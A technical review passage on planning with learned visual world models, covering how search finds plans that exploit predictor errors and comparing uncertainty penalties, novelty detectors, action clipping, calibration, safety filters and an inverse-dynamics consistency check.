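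It is unclear how many of these plans would work when executed, because Psenka and colleagues state that all their metrics measure success "under the learned world model". If this is literally true, an adversarial plan would count as a success. Their short-horizon scores are consistent with this reading. CEM solved 98% to 100% of problems on a version of Wall, far more than its open-loop plans solved when executed in other studies. Different problems or a search that stops at its first success could also explain the gap. The results show that GRASP is a better optimizer over long horizons, but showing that it exploits the predictor less would require executing the plans and comparing their predicted and true costs.

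A later conference poster for *GRASP* adds results on Metaworld's Reach task with a JEPA-WM model, which also uses a frozen encoder. GRASP scored 19%, CEM 12% and gradient descent 6%. In the poster, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues argue that gradients with respect to actions are trustworthy because actions have few dimensions and the training data cover them exhaustively. This may hold for single actions, but a plan is a sequence of actions, and on Cube, Tian and colleagues found adversarial plans made almost entirely of actions within the training range.

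### Shorter searches from better starting points

Two other planners keep the whole world model fixed and limit the range of the search. The experiments use learned encoders, so they are only indirect evidence about DINO features, but neither approach depends on how the encoder learned its features.

Liu and colleagues designed CriticJEPA because gradient search soon stopped reducing the true error in their AntMaze tests. The rank correlation between predicted and true error was 0.41 for recorded action sequences, but −0.03 for plans produced by gradient search through the model.

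Search still helped. The plan the model picked from its own search had an average true error of 24.3, compared with 30.1 for the recorded sequence it picked. Recorded sequences started from similar states but often led away from the goal. The plans found by search were better as a group, but the model could no longer distinguish between them.

CriticJEPA replaces most of the search with a network that proposes action sequences. The network learns from recorded segments, using the state each segment reached as its goal, so it tends to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones and lead toward the goal. With eight proposals per state, the model's rank correlation was 0.28 and the true error of the sequence it ranked best was 23.0, slightly better than after gradient search. Average optimism was 1.2, slightly lower than for the recorded sequences.

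The planner can then improve each proposal with a few gradient steps. A penalty proportional to the squared distance from the original proposal keeps the actions close to it. Success on AntMaze, averaged over three separately trained world models, was:

| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gradient search, up to 90 steps | 67.6% |
| One proposal, no comparison | 44.7% |
| Best of many proposals by predicted cost | 78.7% |
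| Proposals improved for 5 steps, then compared | 89.1% |

The increase from 44.7% to 78.7% shows that the model's predictions are useful for choosing among sensible plans. With one model, success rose from 84.0% without gradient steps to 94.7% with two, and was 90.7% with 20. The decline between two and 20 steps is only six of 150 episodes, so it could be chance, but the extra 18 steps brought no benefit.

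Some of CriticJEPA's gains have little to do with exploitation. On Cube, the proposal network had learned the task from the recordings, so a single proposal solved every episode without any comparison of predicted costs. Gradient search solved about half. On PushT, where single proposals often failed, CriticJEPA raised success from 43.3% to 57.3% with a two-level world model.

LEAP, the planner introduced in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, also starts from a learned proposal but adds a second test of whether the plan reaches the goal. A small decoder estimates the physical state, such as positions, from LeWorldModel's predicted features. The planner minimizes the usual feature distance plus ten times the mean squared difference between the decoded and desired states over the last two predictions. It uses L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature from past gradients,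 and clips actions to the permitted range.

The motivation was a PushT example in which CEM found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, below the expert plan's 4.75. The largest action in CEM's plan was 2.32 times the largest in the expert's. The example shows that the search moved away from familiar actions, but the paper doesn't report the plan's true cost, so the plan was not necessarily adversarial.

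Over 100 trials on each of four tasks, LEAP succeeded 94.8% of the time and CEM 77.5%. Most of this gain came from LEAP's learned starting point, optimizer and limits on actions, rather than from its decoder term. In a separate set of 50 trials per task, these three changes raised the success rate from CEM's 77.0% to 91.0% with the same predicted cost, and adding the decoder term raised it to 96.5%.

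More optimization again failed to help after 10 L-BFGS iterations. Success was 94.0% with 5 iterations, 96.5% with 10 and 91.0% with 20. Most of the drop was on Reacher, where success fell from 92% to 78%. The 10-iteration setting was chosen using these same trials, which probably inflates its success rate a little.

The decoder term also requires the goal's physical state as numbers, so a goal image is no longer enough. The term offers limited protection against false predictions because the decoder works from the predictor's output. If the predictor wrongly puts the block at the goal, the decoded position will probably be there too, and both terms of the objective will be low.

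## Penalties for uncertainty and unfamiliar states

Another way to guard against false predictions is to estimate how likely the predictor is to be wrong about each plan and add that estimate to the plan's cost. If $u(a)$ measures the uncertainty about plan $a$, the planner minimizes

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \lambda\, u(a).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much lower a plan's predicted cost must be to make up for one more unit of uncertainty.

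Penalties for uncertainty and unfamiliar states come from offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from recorded data alone. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, train the policy inside a learned model and discourage it from exploiting the model's errors. MOPO lowers the reward of each imagined step in proportion to the uncertainty of an ensemble, a group of predictors trained for the same job (*World Models*, 2026). MOReL compares the members of its ensemble in pairs and treats states on which they disagree as unknown (Singh, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, 2026).

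A large enough penalty gives a guarantee. Suppose $\lambda u(a)$ is at least as large as the error in the predicted cost of every plan, in either direction. Then the penalized cost never falls below the true cost, and the chosen plan $a^*$ satisfies

$$c(a^*) \le \tilde c(a^*) \le \tilde c(a) \le c(a) + 2\lambda u(a)$$

for every other plan $a$ that the planner compared. If some good plan has a predictable outcome, the planner will choose that plan or one nearly as good. The guarantee fails if $u$ is small for a plan that the model badly mispredicts.

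In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot with a MOPO-style penalty. As $\lambda$ rose, the gap between imagined and simulated reward shrank, but the imagined reward also fell. A small gap shows only that the model predicts the results of the chosen actions well, which is easy if the robot stands still.

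### When the penalty changes the choice

Suppose plan A has a true cost of 0.3 and plan B has a true cost of 1.0. Five predictors estimate each plan's cost, and the planner uses the average of the five estimates as the predicted cost and their standard deviation as $u$. The table compares two versions of plan B, with $\lambda = 2$.

| Plan | Five predicted costs | Average | $u$ | Penalized cost |
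|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.33 |
| B, predictors disagree | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.141 | 0.48 |
| B, predictors share an error | 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.23 |

Without a penalty, the planner picks B because its average predicted cost is lower. If the predictors disagree about B, the penalty reverses the choice. B's penalized cost of 0.48 is still less than half its true cost, so the guarantee above doesn't apply. The planner still chooses correctly because the penalty only has to outweigh B's 0.1 advantage in average predicted cost, which it does for any $\lambda$ above 0.79.

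If the predictors all make the same mistake about B, both plans get the same penalty, and no value of $\lambda$ helps. Five predictors trained on the same recordings can easily share a mistake, because the recordings may be wrong or leave out a situation.

Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrate this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that has to avoid obstacles. They trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories, then added a slippery region where the car moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed when the car entered the region, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. A map of the disagreement across the floor showed no noticeable difference between the slippery region and the rest. Their world model was a Dreamer model, which learns its own encoder, but a frozen encoder would not have given the predictors any information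 about the extra speed either.

### Disagreement among five predictors on Wall

Tian and colleagues tested a disagreement penalty on DINO features. They trained four predictors for Wall in addition to the released one, and penalized plans on which the five disagreed. On 148 problems without replanning, the penalty raised CEM's success rate after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.61. Stopping the unpenalized search at its best iteration gave a slightly lower rate of 0.56.

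They did not use a fixed $\lambda$. In each iteration, they set it to

$$\lambda = \beta\, \frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(u)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over that iteration's candidates and $\beta$ is a constant. With $\beta = 1$, differences in uncertainty affect the ranking about as much as differences in predicted cost. As the search narrows and the predicted costs converge, the penalty shrinks with them instead of taking over.

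The penalty probably helps because the adversarial plans on Wall use unusually large actions. These plans exploit wrong position labels, and predictors trained on the same labels should all learn the same error, so a gain from penalizing their disagreement is surprising. However, the predictors have little data on large actions and may extrapolate from the shared error in different ways. The penalty would then work by keeping actions near the training range, and it would leave the error in place for ordinary actions. Correcting the labels raised success to 0.82, so the ensemble recovered about half of the success lost to the wrong labels.

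Five predictors also require more computation than one. Four extra networks have to be trained, and if each predictor rolls out every candidate, a single plan takes 225,000 predictions instead of 45,000. A penalty based on a single small inverse-dynamics model scored higher on the same problems.

This is a single result from a task whose data has a known fault. It shows that disagreement can steer a search away from adversarial plans in DINO feature space, but it gives little evidence of how much disagreement would help on a task like Metaworld, where DINO-WM's predictions tend to be more optimistic for the plans that fail.

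Disagreement may also be a less reliable measure of prediction error over longer rollouts. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that in Dreamer-type models, disagreement reflected the error of individual steps but not the error that built up over many steps. Long rollouts drifted toward familiar regions of feature space, where the predictors agreed again even though their predictions had moved further from reality. DINO-WM's five-step rollouts leave less time for such drift, but each step covers five actions.

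### Spread across noise samples

A single predictor can also produce a spread of outcomes if it takes random noise as an extra input. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) trains such a predictor with flow matching, which learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble the data. For each candidate plan, it draws ten noise samples, predicts an outcome from each, and averages the variance of the predicted features.

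They then subtract this variance from the cost instead of adding it, which rewards uncertainty. Their tasks involve goals the robot may not see at first, such as a refrigerator behind a cabinet. High variance in these tasks means the recordings contain many different things that could come into view, so going to look is useful.

Most of these experiments use an encoder trained with the predictor, but the tests in the kitchen simulator Robocasa use a frozen DINOv3 encoder. The robot reached its goal in 71.7% of 60 episodes without the reward for uncertainty and 80.0% with it. The reward helped when the goal was hidden. In episodes where the robot could initially see less than half of the goal, successes rose from one in six to five in six. When it could see at least 95% of the goal, successes fell from 21 of 22 to 19 of 22, possibly by chance.

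The same quantity could serve as a penalty, but these experiments don't test that. It would measure something different from disagreement between predictors. **Aleatoric** uncertainty comes from outcomes that the available information doesn't determine, while **epistemic** uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. A well-trained noise-driven predictor has a wide spread where the recordings show varied outcomes, but its spread could be wide or narrow where there are no recordings. An adversarial plan relies on such gaps, so a narrow spread there would offer no protection.

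### Learned novelty detectors

Instead of comparing predictions with one another, a planner can check whether the predicted states resemble the training data. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, added such a check to DINO-WM. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the DINOv2 features of the training images. It reconstructs familiar features well and unfamiliar ones poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as a measure of novelty. CEM then minimizes

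$$\| \hat z_T - z_g \|^2 + w \sum_{t} \| \mathrm{VAE}(\hat z_t) - \hat z_t \|^2,$$

with both distances averaged over the features. The sum covers every predicted state, so a plan pays for passing through strange states even if it ends in a familiar one.

Jing and Boularias deliberately used small training sets to get imperfect predictors. They used 100 random trajectories for pushing loose particles, 1,000 for a rope and 100 short ones for a cloth. The table gives the Chamfer distance between the final and goal shapes, where lower is better. This distance is based on how far each point of one shape is from the nearest point of the other.

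| Task | No penalty (DINO-WM) | $w = 0.125$ | $w = 0.25$ | $w = 0.375$ | $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The headline reductions in distance, 7% for particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth, use the best weight for each task. They are probably too high, because each is an average over only five scenes, and picking the best of four weights on those same scenes favors lucky results. The cloth scores also rise and fall as the weight increases, which suggests a lot of noise. Still, 11 of the 12 penalized settings beat plain DINO-WM, so the penalty probably helps when training data is scarce.

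In the decoded examples, the predicted images also matched the real outcomes more closely with the penalty. We would expect this if the unpenalized search had been exploiting the predictor. But Jing and Boularias did not measure how often plans failed despite a low predicted cost, and a search that stays near the training data could do better simply because the predictor is more precise there.

### Scores for telling failed plans from working ones

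An agent could also use a good enough uncertainty score to decide whether to trust a finished plan. Tian and colleagues tested this on the Wall and Cube problems that CEM had solved at some iteration. The plans from later iterations either still worked or had turned adversarial. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each score separated the two groups. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed plan gets a worse score than a randomly chosen working one, so a perfect score has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

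| Score | Computed from | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | prediction | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance to nearest training features | prediction | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | prediction | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action | actions | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Wall uses DINO features, and Cube uses features learned by LeWorldModel. The other novelty scores include the one from Jing and Boularias. None of the scores based on the prediction did much better than guessing, and distance to the training data did slightly worse.

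The reason is that the model predicts an adversarial plan will end in an ordinary scene with the agent at its goal. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted final features were as close to the training data as those of a real image. They were this close because the search had run for 30 iterations to make the predicted end resemble a real goal image.

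Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe the same weakness in a Dreamer-type model. When a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that the training data never showed, the model predicts that it reappears somewhere safe. They used several novelty scores to learn which states of the car were unsafe. A density estimate based on the predicted state alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, averaged over safe and unsafe states. Including the action raised it to 0.92, and an ensemble that compared predictions for each state and action reached 0.94. The state that the model predicts next can look normal, so the error is easier to detect from the combination of state and action.

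This suggests that disagreement between predictors would do better than the scores in the table, because it depends on the actions as well as the predicted states. Tian and colleagues used disagreement only as a penalty and don't report its AUROC.

### How a weak score can still guide a search

An uncertainty score with an AUROC near 0.5 can still be useful as a penalty, because a planner only compares plans for the same problem. Suppose there are ten problems, each with one working plan and one failing plan. The working and failing plans have uncertainties of 1 and 2 in the first problem, 3 and 4 in the second, and so on up to 19 and 20. A planner that chose the plan with the lower uncertainty would be correct every time. But someone judging a single plan wouldn't know whether an uncertainty of 8 is high for that problem. Across all ten problems, the failing plan has the higher uncertainty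 in only 55 of the 100 possible pairs of failing and working plans, which gives an AUROC of 0.55.

The penalty also affects the search from the first iterations, before there is a finished plan to test. At that stage, the candidates still differ in where they go and how large their actions are, so their uncertainties differ too. Slightly favoring predictable candidates shifts the elites, the next population is drawn around them, and the shift accumulates over 30 iterations. By the end, the search may be in a different region of the action space than it would have reached without the penalty. Tian and colleagues similarly argue that a penalty doesn't have to identify adversarial plans if it tends to be larger for them.

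However, a weak score just adds noise to the ranking if it is no higher for failing plans than for successful ones within the same problem. Once a score is part of the cost, the search also minimizes it and can find plans for which the uncertainty estimate is wrong, just as it finds plans for which the predicted cost is wrong. With an ensemble, these are plans on which all the predictors make the same mistake.

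### Keeping actions within the training range

The simplest way to avoid unfamiliar plans is to forbid unfamiliar actions. Tian and colleagues clipped every action that CEM sampled to the range found in the training data, with these results after 30 iterations:

| | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without clipping | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Success with clipping | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
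| Adversarial rate without clipping | 52% | 16% | 7% |
| Adversarial rate with clipping | 37% | 16% | 1% |

Clipping helped on Wall, where the adversarial plans rely on large actions, but the search had still lost more than a third of its solved problems by the end. On Cube, clipping didn't change the adversarial rate, because the adversarial plans there consist mostly of ordinary actions, which a limit on single actions can't exclude.

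A lower adversarial rate doesn't always mean a better planner. On TwoRoom, the search almost stopped losing solutions, yet the success rate fell by seven percentage points. Together, these figures imply that the share of problems solved at some iteration dropped from 83% to about 71%, whereas on Wall it stayed at about 82%. Some TwoRoom goals may require larger moves than the recordings contain, and the model may predict those moves correctly. An uncertainty penalty is more flexible than clipping here because it still allows a large action if the predicted benefit is big enough.

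### Whether the uncertainty has the right size

A penalty that ranks plans well can still underestimate the model's error. Singh tested an ensemble of five models that predict a four-legged robot's movements from joint angles and similar measurements instead of images. Over 100-step rollouts, the ensemble's spread had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, but the errors were far larger than the spread implied. Only 4.6% of errors fell within the spread, compared with the 68% expected if it were a correct standard deviation for Gaussian errors.

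Two design choices explain part of this. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so their disagreement can't reveal errors that come from the shared part. The software also feeds the average of the five predictions back to all of them after each step, which prevents their differences from accumulating. When Singh rolled out each predictor on its own predictions instead, the share of errors within the spread rose to 33%. Fully separate predictors did better still, but their spread was also too small.

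An error in the overall scale matters little for planning. If $u$ is ten times too small for every plan, a $\lambda$ ten times larger makes up for it, and the normalization that Tian and colleagues use does this automatically. A scale error that grows along the rollout is more serious. Singh's spread would need to be 6.6 times as large after one step, but 31 times as large over 100 steps, to cover the right share of errors. A planner that sums uncertainty over a rollout with equal weight on every step would penalize late errors too little.

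Conformal prediction is a standard way to calibrate a bound on the model's error. It measures the model's errors on held-out examples and takes, say, their 90th percentile as a radius. If new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, the error stays within this radius at least 90% of the time, regardless of the model. But a planner chooses its own actions, which may come from a different distribution.

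Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured how much this matters for a released DINO-WM model trained on the DROID recordings. They used 192 one-step transitions from 15 episodes with a real Franka arm. To simulate a change of policy, they calibrated the radius on samples that favored small arm movements and tested it on samples that favored large ones. The model, the camera images and the physics stayed the same.

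| Difference between the two distributions | Errors within the 90% radius | After reweighting | Effective calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The first column gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Under the strongest shift, a radius that should have covered 90% of errors covered 55%, because this model's errors grow with the size of the movement (rank correlation 0.82).

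Mittal and Gupta restored the coverage by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new policy's choices. They derived the weights from a classifier trained to distinguish the calibration movements from the new policy's. This requires examples of the new actions but not their outcomes. However, a few examples receive most of the weight, so 500 samples have an effective sample size of only 73. Capping the weights at five made better use of the samples but reduced coverage under the strongest shift to 83.8%.

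This experiment did not use a planner, which would make the problem harder for at least two reasons. Reweighting works only if the calibration data include examples of every kind of action the planner chooses, but adversarial plans often use actions or sequences missing from the data. Also, if the planner uses the radius to choose its plans, its choices change, so the weights must change too.

Even a correct radius may not improve a plan. Suppose the error in the final predicted features is at most $q$ for every plan. By the triangle inequality,

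$$\sqrt{c(a)} \le \sqrt{\hat c(a)} + q.$$

Because $q$ raises the bound equally for all plans, the plan with the lowest upper bound is also the one with the lowest predicted cost. A bound can change the planner's choice only if it is wider for some plans than for others. An engineer can use calibration to judge how far to trust the predictions overall, but avoiding adversarial plans depends on correctly ranking plans by their uncertainty.

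### Safety filters and observed errors

A latent safety filter is a separate program that uses a world model to check each action before the robot executes it, and replaces the action with a safer one if it predicts danger. Seo and colleagues built a filter that also treats high uncertainty as a danger. An ensemble estimates the uncertainty of each predicted step, and conformal prediction sets a threshold from familiar recordings. The filter learns to keep the robot out of any state from which it could no longer avoid a known failure or a step whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

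In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the full filter, which accounted for it. When the ensemble score also included aleatoric uncertainty, failures fell to 18%, but the arm ran out of time in 28% of attempts instead of 8%.

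The conformal threshold in this filter limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect a wrong prediction, as Cao and Bansal's test on the slippery car showed. Their alternative uses the robot's past prediction errors, which it measures by comparing the predicted features with those of the new image after every step. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible next states and acts on the worst of them. On a real arm carrying a tomato in a dustpan, with delayed camera images, it prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter.

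Both filters use Dreamer-type models, so they are only indirect evidence about DINO features. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* uses observed errors with DINO-WM itself, but for a different problem, in which a faulty motor changes the robot's commands. Its method checks whether the difference between the predicted and observed features points in a direction that such a fault would produce. The method was developed on LeWorldModel, where correcting for the fault raised success on PushT from 65% to 86%, and it transferred to DINO-WM without retuning.

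An observed error is harder for a search to exploit than an uncertainty estimate because it comes from the real environment. But it is available only after the robot has acted. The robot can then slow down or search again, but it must still use the model's own estimates to choose among untried plans.

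## Checking planned actions against predicted states

Before the agent moves, the planner has the actions of each candidate plan and the states the model predicts for them. If the model is wrong about a plan, the predicted states may not match the actions. Suppose the actions add up to a move of 40 units to the right, but the predicted states show the agent stopping at a goal 20 units away. The recordings show how far such actions move an agent in open space, so a program can detect the mismatch without knowing where the agent would actually end up.

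To detect mismatches between planned actions and predicted states, the planner needs an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers the action taken between two states. This network is trained on the same recordings as the predictor. During the search, the planner applies it to each pair of consecutive predicted states, compares the inferred action with the planned one, and adds the difference to the objective it minimizes. This check gives up some of the simplicity of DINO-WM, whose lack of a pre-learned inverse model Zhou and colleagues had presented as an advantage.

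### ACID

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) proposed this check because the usual planning cost evaluates only the last predicted state, and a predicted trajectory can look convincing even if the real one drifts away from it. ACID computes the mismatch at every predicted step and automatically scales its weight to the planning cost. Across four world models and six tasks, including rigid and deformable objects and visual navigation, it improved planning and matched the ordinary planner's accuracy with much less computation.

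Tian and colleagues tested the same idea on DINO-WM's adversarial plans. Their own small inverse network inferred all five actions in each block, as ACID's does, and they used the weight that ACID reports for DINO-WM. On Wall, this raised CEM's open-loop success from 0.39 to 0.64 but lowered its success with replanning from 0.88 to 0.76. They argue that the check would work better if the network did not have to infer single actions, because two states five actions apart do not contain that information.

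### Two states and a block of five actions

Suppose an agent moves across an open floor, and each action is a displacement in two dimensions. It starts at (0, 0), and the model predicts that it will reach (5, 0) after a block of five actions. Many blocks would take it there, including five equal steps and one large step followed by four pauses.

An inverse network trained with squared error learns to output the average of the action blocks that fit the two states. If every order of actions is equally common in the recordings, that average is five steps of (1, 0). The table compares this average with four planned blocks, assuming the model predicts that all four end at (5, 0).

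| Planned block | Sum | Squared mismatch, single actions | Squared mismatch, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) five times | (5, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 0) | (5, 0) | 6 | 0 |
| (5, 0), then four pauses | (5, 0) | 20 | 0 |
| (2, 0) five times | (10, 0) | 5 | 25 |

Only the last block contradicts its prediction, since it would move the agent to (10, 0). Yet a penalty on single actions penalizes it less than the two uneven blocks, which do lead to the predicted (5, 0). A penalty on the sum of the actions correctly identifies the last block as the inconsistent one.

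Tian and colleagues show that the single-action mismatch always splits into two parts. For a block $a$ of $k$ actions and a network output $\tilde g$,

$$\|\tilde g - a\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{k}\,\| s(\tilde g) - s(a) \|^2 + \|\tilde g^{\perp} - a^{\perp}\|^2 ,$$

where $s$ adds up the actions of a block and $\perp$ subtracts their mean from each. The first part compares the sums. The second compares how the actions vary within the block, which the two states don't reveal if only the sum affects the outcome. Even the best possible network would then penalize genuine plans for being uneven.

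On TwoRoom, a network that predicted the block's sum reached an $R^2$ of 0.96 on held-out data, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. A second network, which predicted the single actions, scored −0.04. Giving the second network more than twenty times the parameters and three times the training raised its score by at most 0.02.

*Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) also reports a negative $R^2$ in all four of its environments for an inverse network that spans five steps. Over ten steps, $R^2$ fell to −16.8 on PushT. A network that always guessed the mean would score zero, so ambiguity alone can't explain a score that low. The network must also have fitted the data badly.

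### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues therefore read back only the sum. They call their method the round-trip check, because it goes from actions to predicted states and back. The inverse network $g_\phi$ has two hidden layers of 512 units. It trains on consecutive encoded frames from the recordings with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| g_\phi(z_t, z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2 ,$$

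where $a_t$ is the block of actions recorded between the two frames. The encoder and the predictor stay as they are.

During planning, the network receives predicted states instead of encoded frames. For a plan of $H$ blocks, the residual is the average mismatch:

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big\| g_\phi(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \big\|^2 .$$

The planner then minimizes

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\, \frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a),$$

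where the ratio of standard deviations scales the penalty as it did for the ensemble. This normalization comes from ACID. Only $\beta$ needs tuning. Tian and colleagues chose it from 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, using about 50 separate problems for each task and protocol.

Suppose the model prefers an adversarial plan $a^{\text{adv}}$ to a genuine plan $a^{\text{gen}}$. Writing $\lambda$ for the whole weight $\beta\,\sigma(\hat c)/\sigma(r)$, the penalized cost of the genuine plan is lower when

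$$\lambda\,\big[\, r(a^{\text{adv}}) - r(a^{\text{gen}}) \,\big] \;>\; \hat c(a^{\text{gen}}) - \hat c(a^{\text{adv}}) .$$

The left side is the extra penalty on the adversarial plan, and the right side is that plan's false advantage in predicted cost. If the predicted costs are 0.10 for the adversarial plan and 0.15 for the genuine one, and their residuals are 0.30 and 0.05, any $\lambda$ above 0.2 reverses the choice. If the residuals are equal, no value of $\lambda$ can reverse it.

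As with an uncertainty penalty, only the difference between the plans' residuals matters, so a genuine plan can have a large residual and still be chosen. The search must also find the genuine plan, which the penalty can make more likely.

The check adds little computation. The inverse network has at most 4.3% as many parameters as the predictor, and training it took 4.5 minutes on Wall and 15 minutes on Cube. The check lengthened planning by 0.2% on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

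### Success with and without the check

The table gives the open-loop success of the final plan for the same thirteen combinations whose adversarial rates Tian and colleagues measured. For MPPI, they measured success by executing a plan sampled from the final distribution, whereas they had used the average plan to measure the adversarial rate.

| Task | World model | Planner | Success without check | Success with check | Adversarial rate without check |
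|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
| PushT | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
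| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

With CEM on Wall, the check reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Predicted cost also tracked true cost more closely: at iteration 20, 80% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs, compared with 44% without the check. The success rate was 0.76, well above the ensemble penalty's 0.61 and close to the 0.82 of the model fine-tuned on corrected position labels, though the check used no information about those labels.

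Reading back the sum also beat reading back single actions on Wall at both weights that Tian and colleagues compared. The success rates were 0.72 for the sum and 0.64 for single actions with $\beta = 0.5$, and 0.76 and 0.52 with $\beta = 1$. A larger weight hurts the single-action version because it also increases the unjustified penalty on uneven plans.

The check helps CEM find good plans as well as keep them. On Cube, plain CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 76% of the problems, while the final plan with the check solved 79%, so the penalty must have led the search to some solutions it would otherwise have missed. Cube is also the best evidence that the check helps with more than the label fault, although LeWorldModel learns its own encoder.

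With frozen DINO features, the check has produced clear gains only on Wall. Tian and colleagues did not test it on Metaworld, where DINO-WM's predictions tend to favor the plans that fail. It is therefore unknown how much the check would help with DINO features on a task where the false predictions come from contact with objects rather than a labeling error.

### Costs on planners that were already sound

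DINO-WM had no adversarial plans for the check to remove on PushT or PointMaze, and its success fell from 46 to 44 of 50 problems on PushT and from 50 to 46 on PointMaze. Either drop could be chance, since even losing four problems and gaining none gives a p-value of about 0.13 in the two-sided sign test that Tian and colleagues use. But JEPA-WM's success on PushT fell by 15 percentage points, so the check probably does harm on at least some tasks. The smallest weight Tian and colleagues considered was 0.25, so tuning could not switch the check off.

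One likely reason is that the sum of the actions doesn't determine the outcome on these tasks. In PointMaze, the actions are forces. A push at the start of a block sends the ball rolling for the remaining four steps, while the same push at the end barely moves it. The forces have the same sum in both cases, but the ball ends up in different places, so the distance it travels isn't enough to work out the sum. On PushT, the block's motion depends on when and where the pusher touches it.

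The check has the same limit on Reacher, where the planner did need repair. CEM lost 47% of the problems it had solved there, but the check raised success by only four percentage points. The effect of a torque depends on the arm's pose and speed. Even on Wall, the sum is not always recoverable, because an agent pressed against the wall stays in the same place when it pushes harder.

Across fourteen settings, including TwoRoom with re-estimated network statistics, the gain from the check had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the planner's adversarial rate. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring that rate first and not adding the check to sound planners. This works in a simulator, but measuring the rate on a physical robot is laborious, so an engineer may have to decide whether to use the check without knowing the rate.

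### Predictions that are consistent but wrong

The check compares a plan only with the model's prediction. If the prediction is wrong but fits the planned actions, the residual is small and the plan gets little or no penalty.

This could easily happen in manipulation tasks. In Jia and colleagues' example, where the real door stops halfway, the arm's predicted path could match its actions exactly while only the door's predicted position is wrong. An inverse network would infer the correct actions from the arm's motion, and the plan would pass. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses a similar score for models that generate actions and future images together. A high score means that the actions and images give "compatible descriptions" of the robot's motion, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

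Small errors can also pass the check. In *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) searched near recorded actions for alternatives whose predicted outcomes were closer to the recorded outcome than the model's prediction for the recorded action. They found such actions in four environments. When they executed one from the same simulator state, it ended further from the recorded outcome, so a planner with that outcome as its goal would have preferred the worse action.

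The round-trip check would do little about these cases. An accurate inverse network would recover roughly the recorded action from the predicted state, and the planned action is close to the recorded one, so the residual would be small. Wang and colleagues instead retrain the world model with an extra loss that applies when the nearby alternatives have a lower average error than the recorded actions. For a model already trained with inverse dynamics, this raised success from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict version of TwoRoom and from 66.2% to 72.4% on a strict version of Cube. Both retrained models learn their own encoders.

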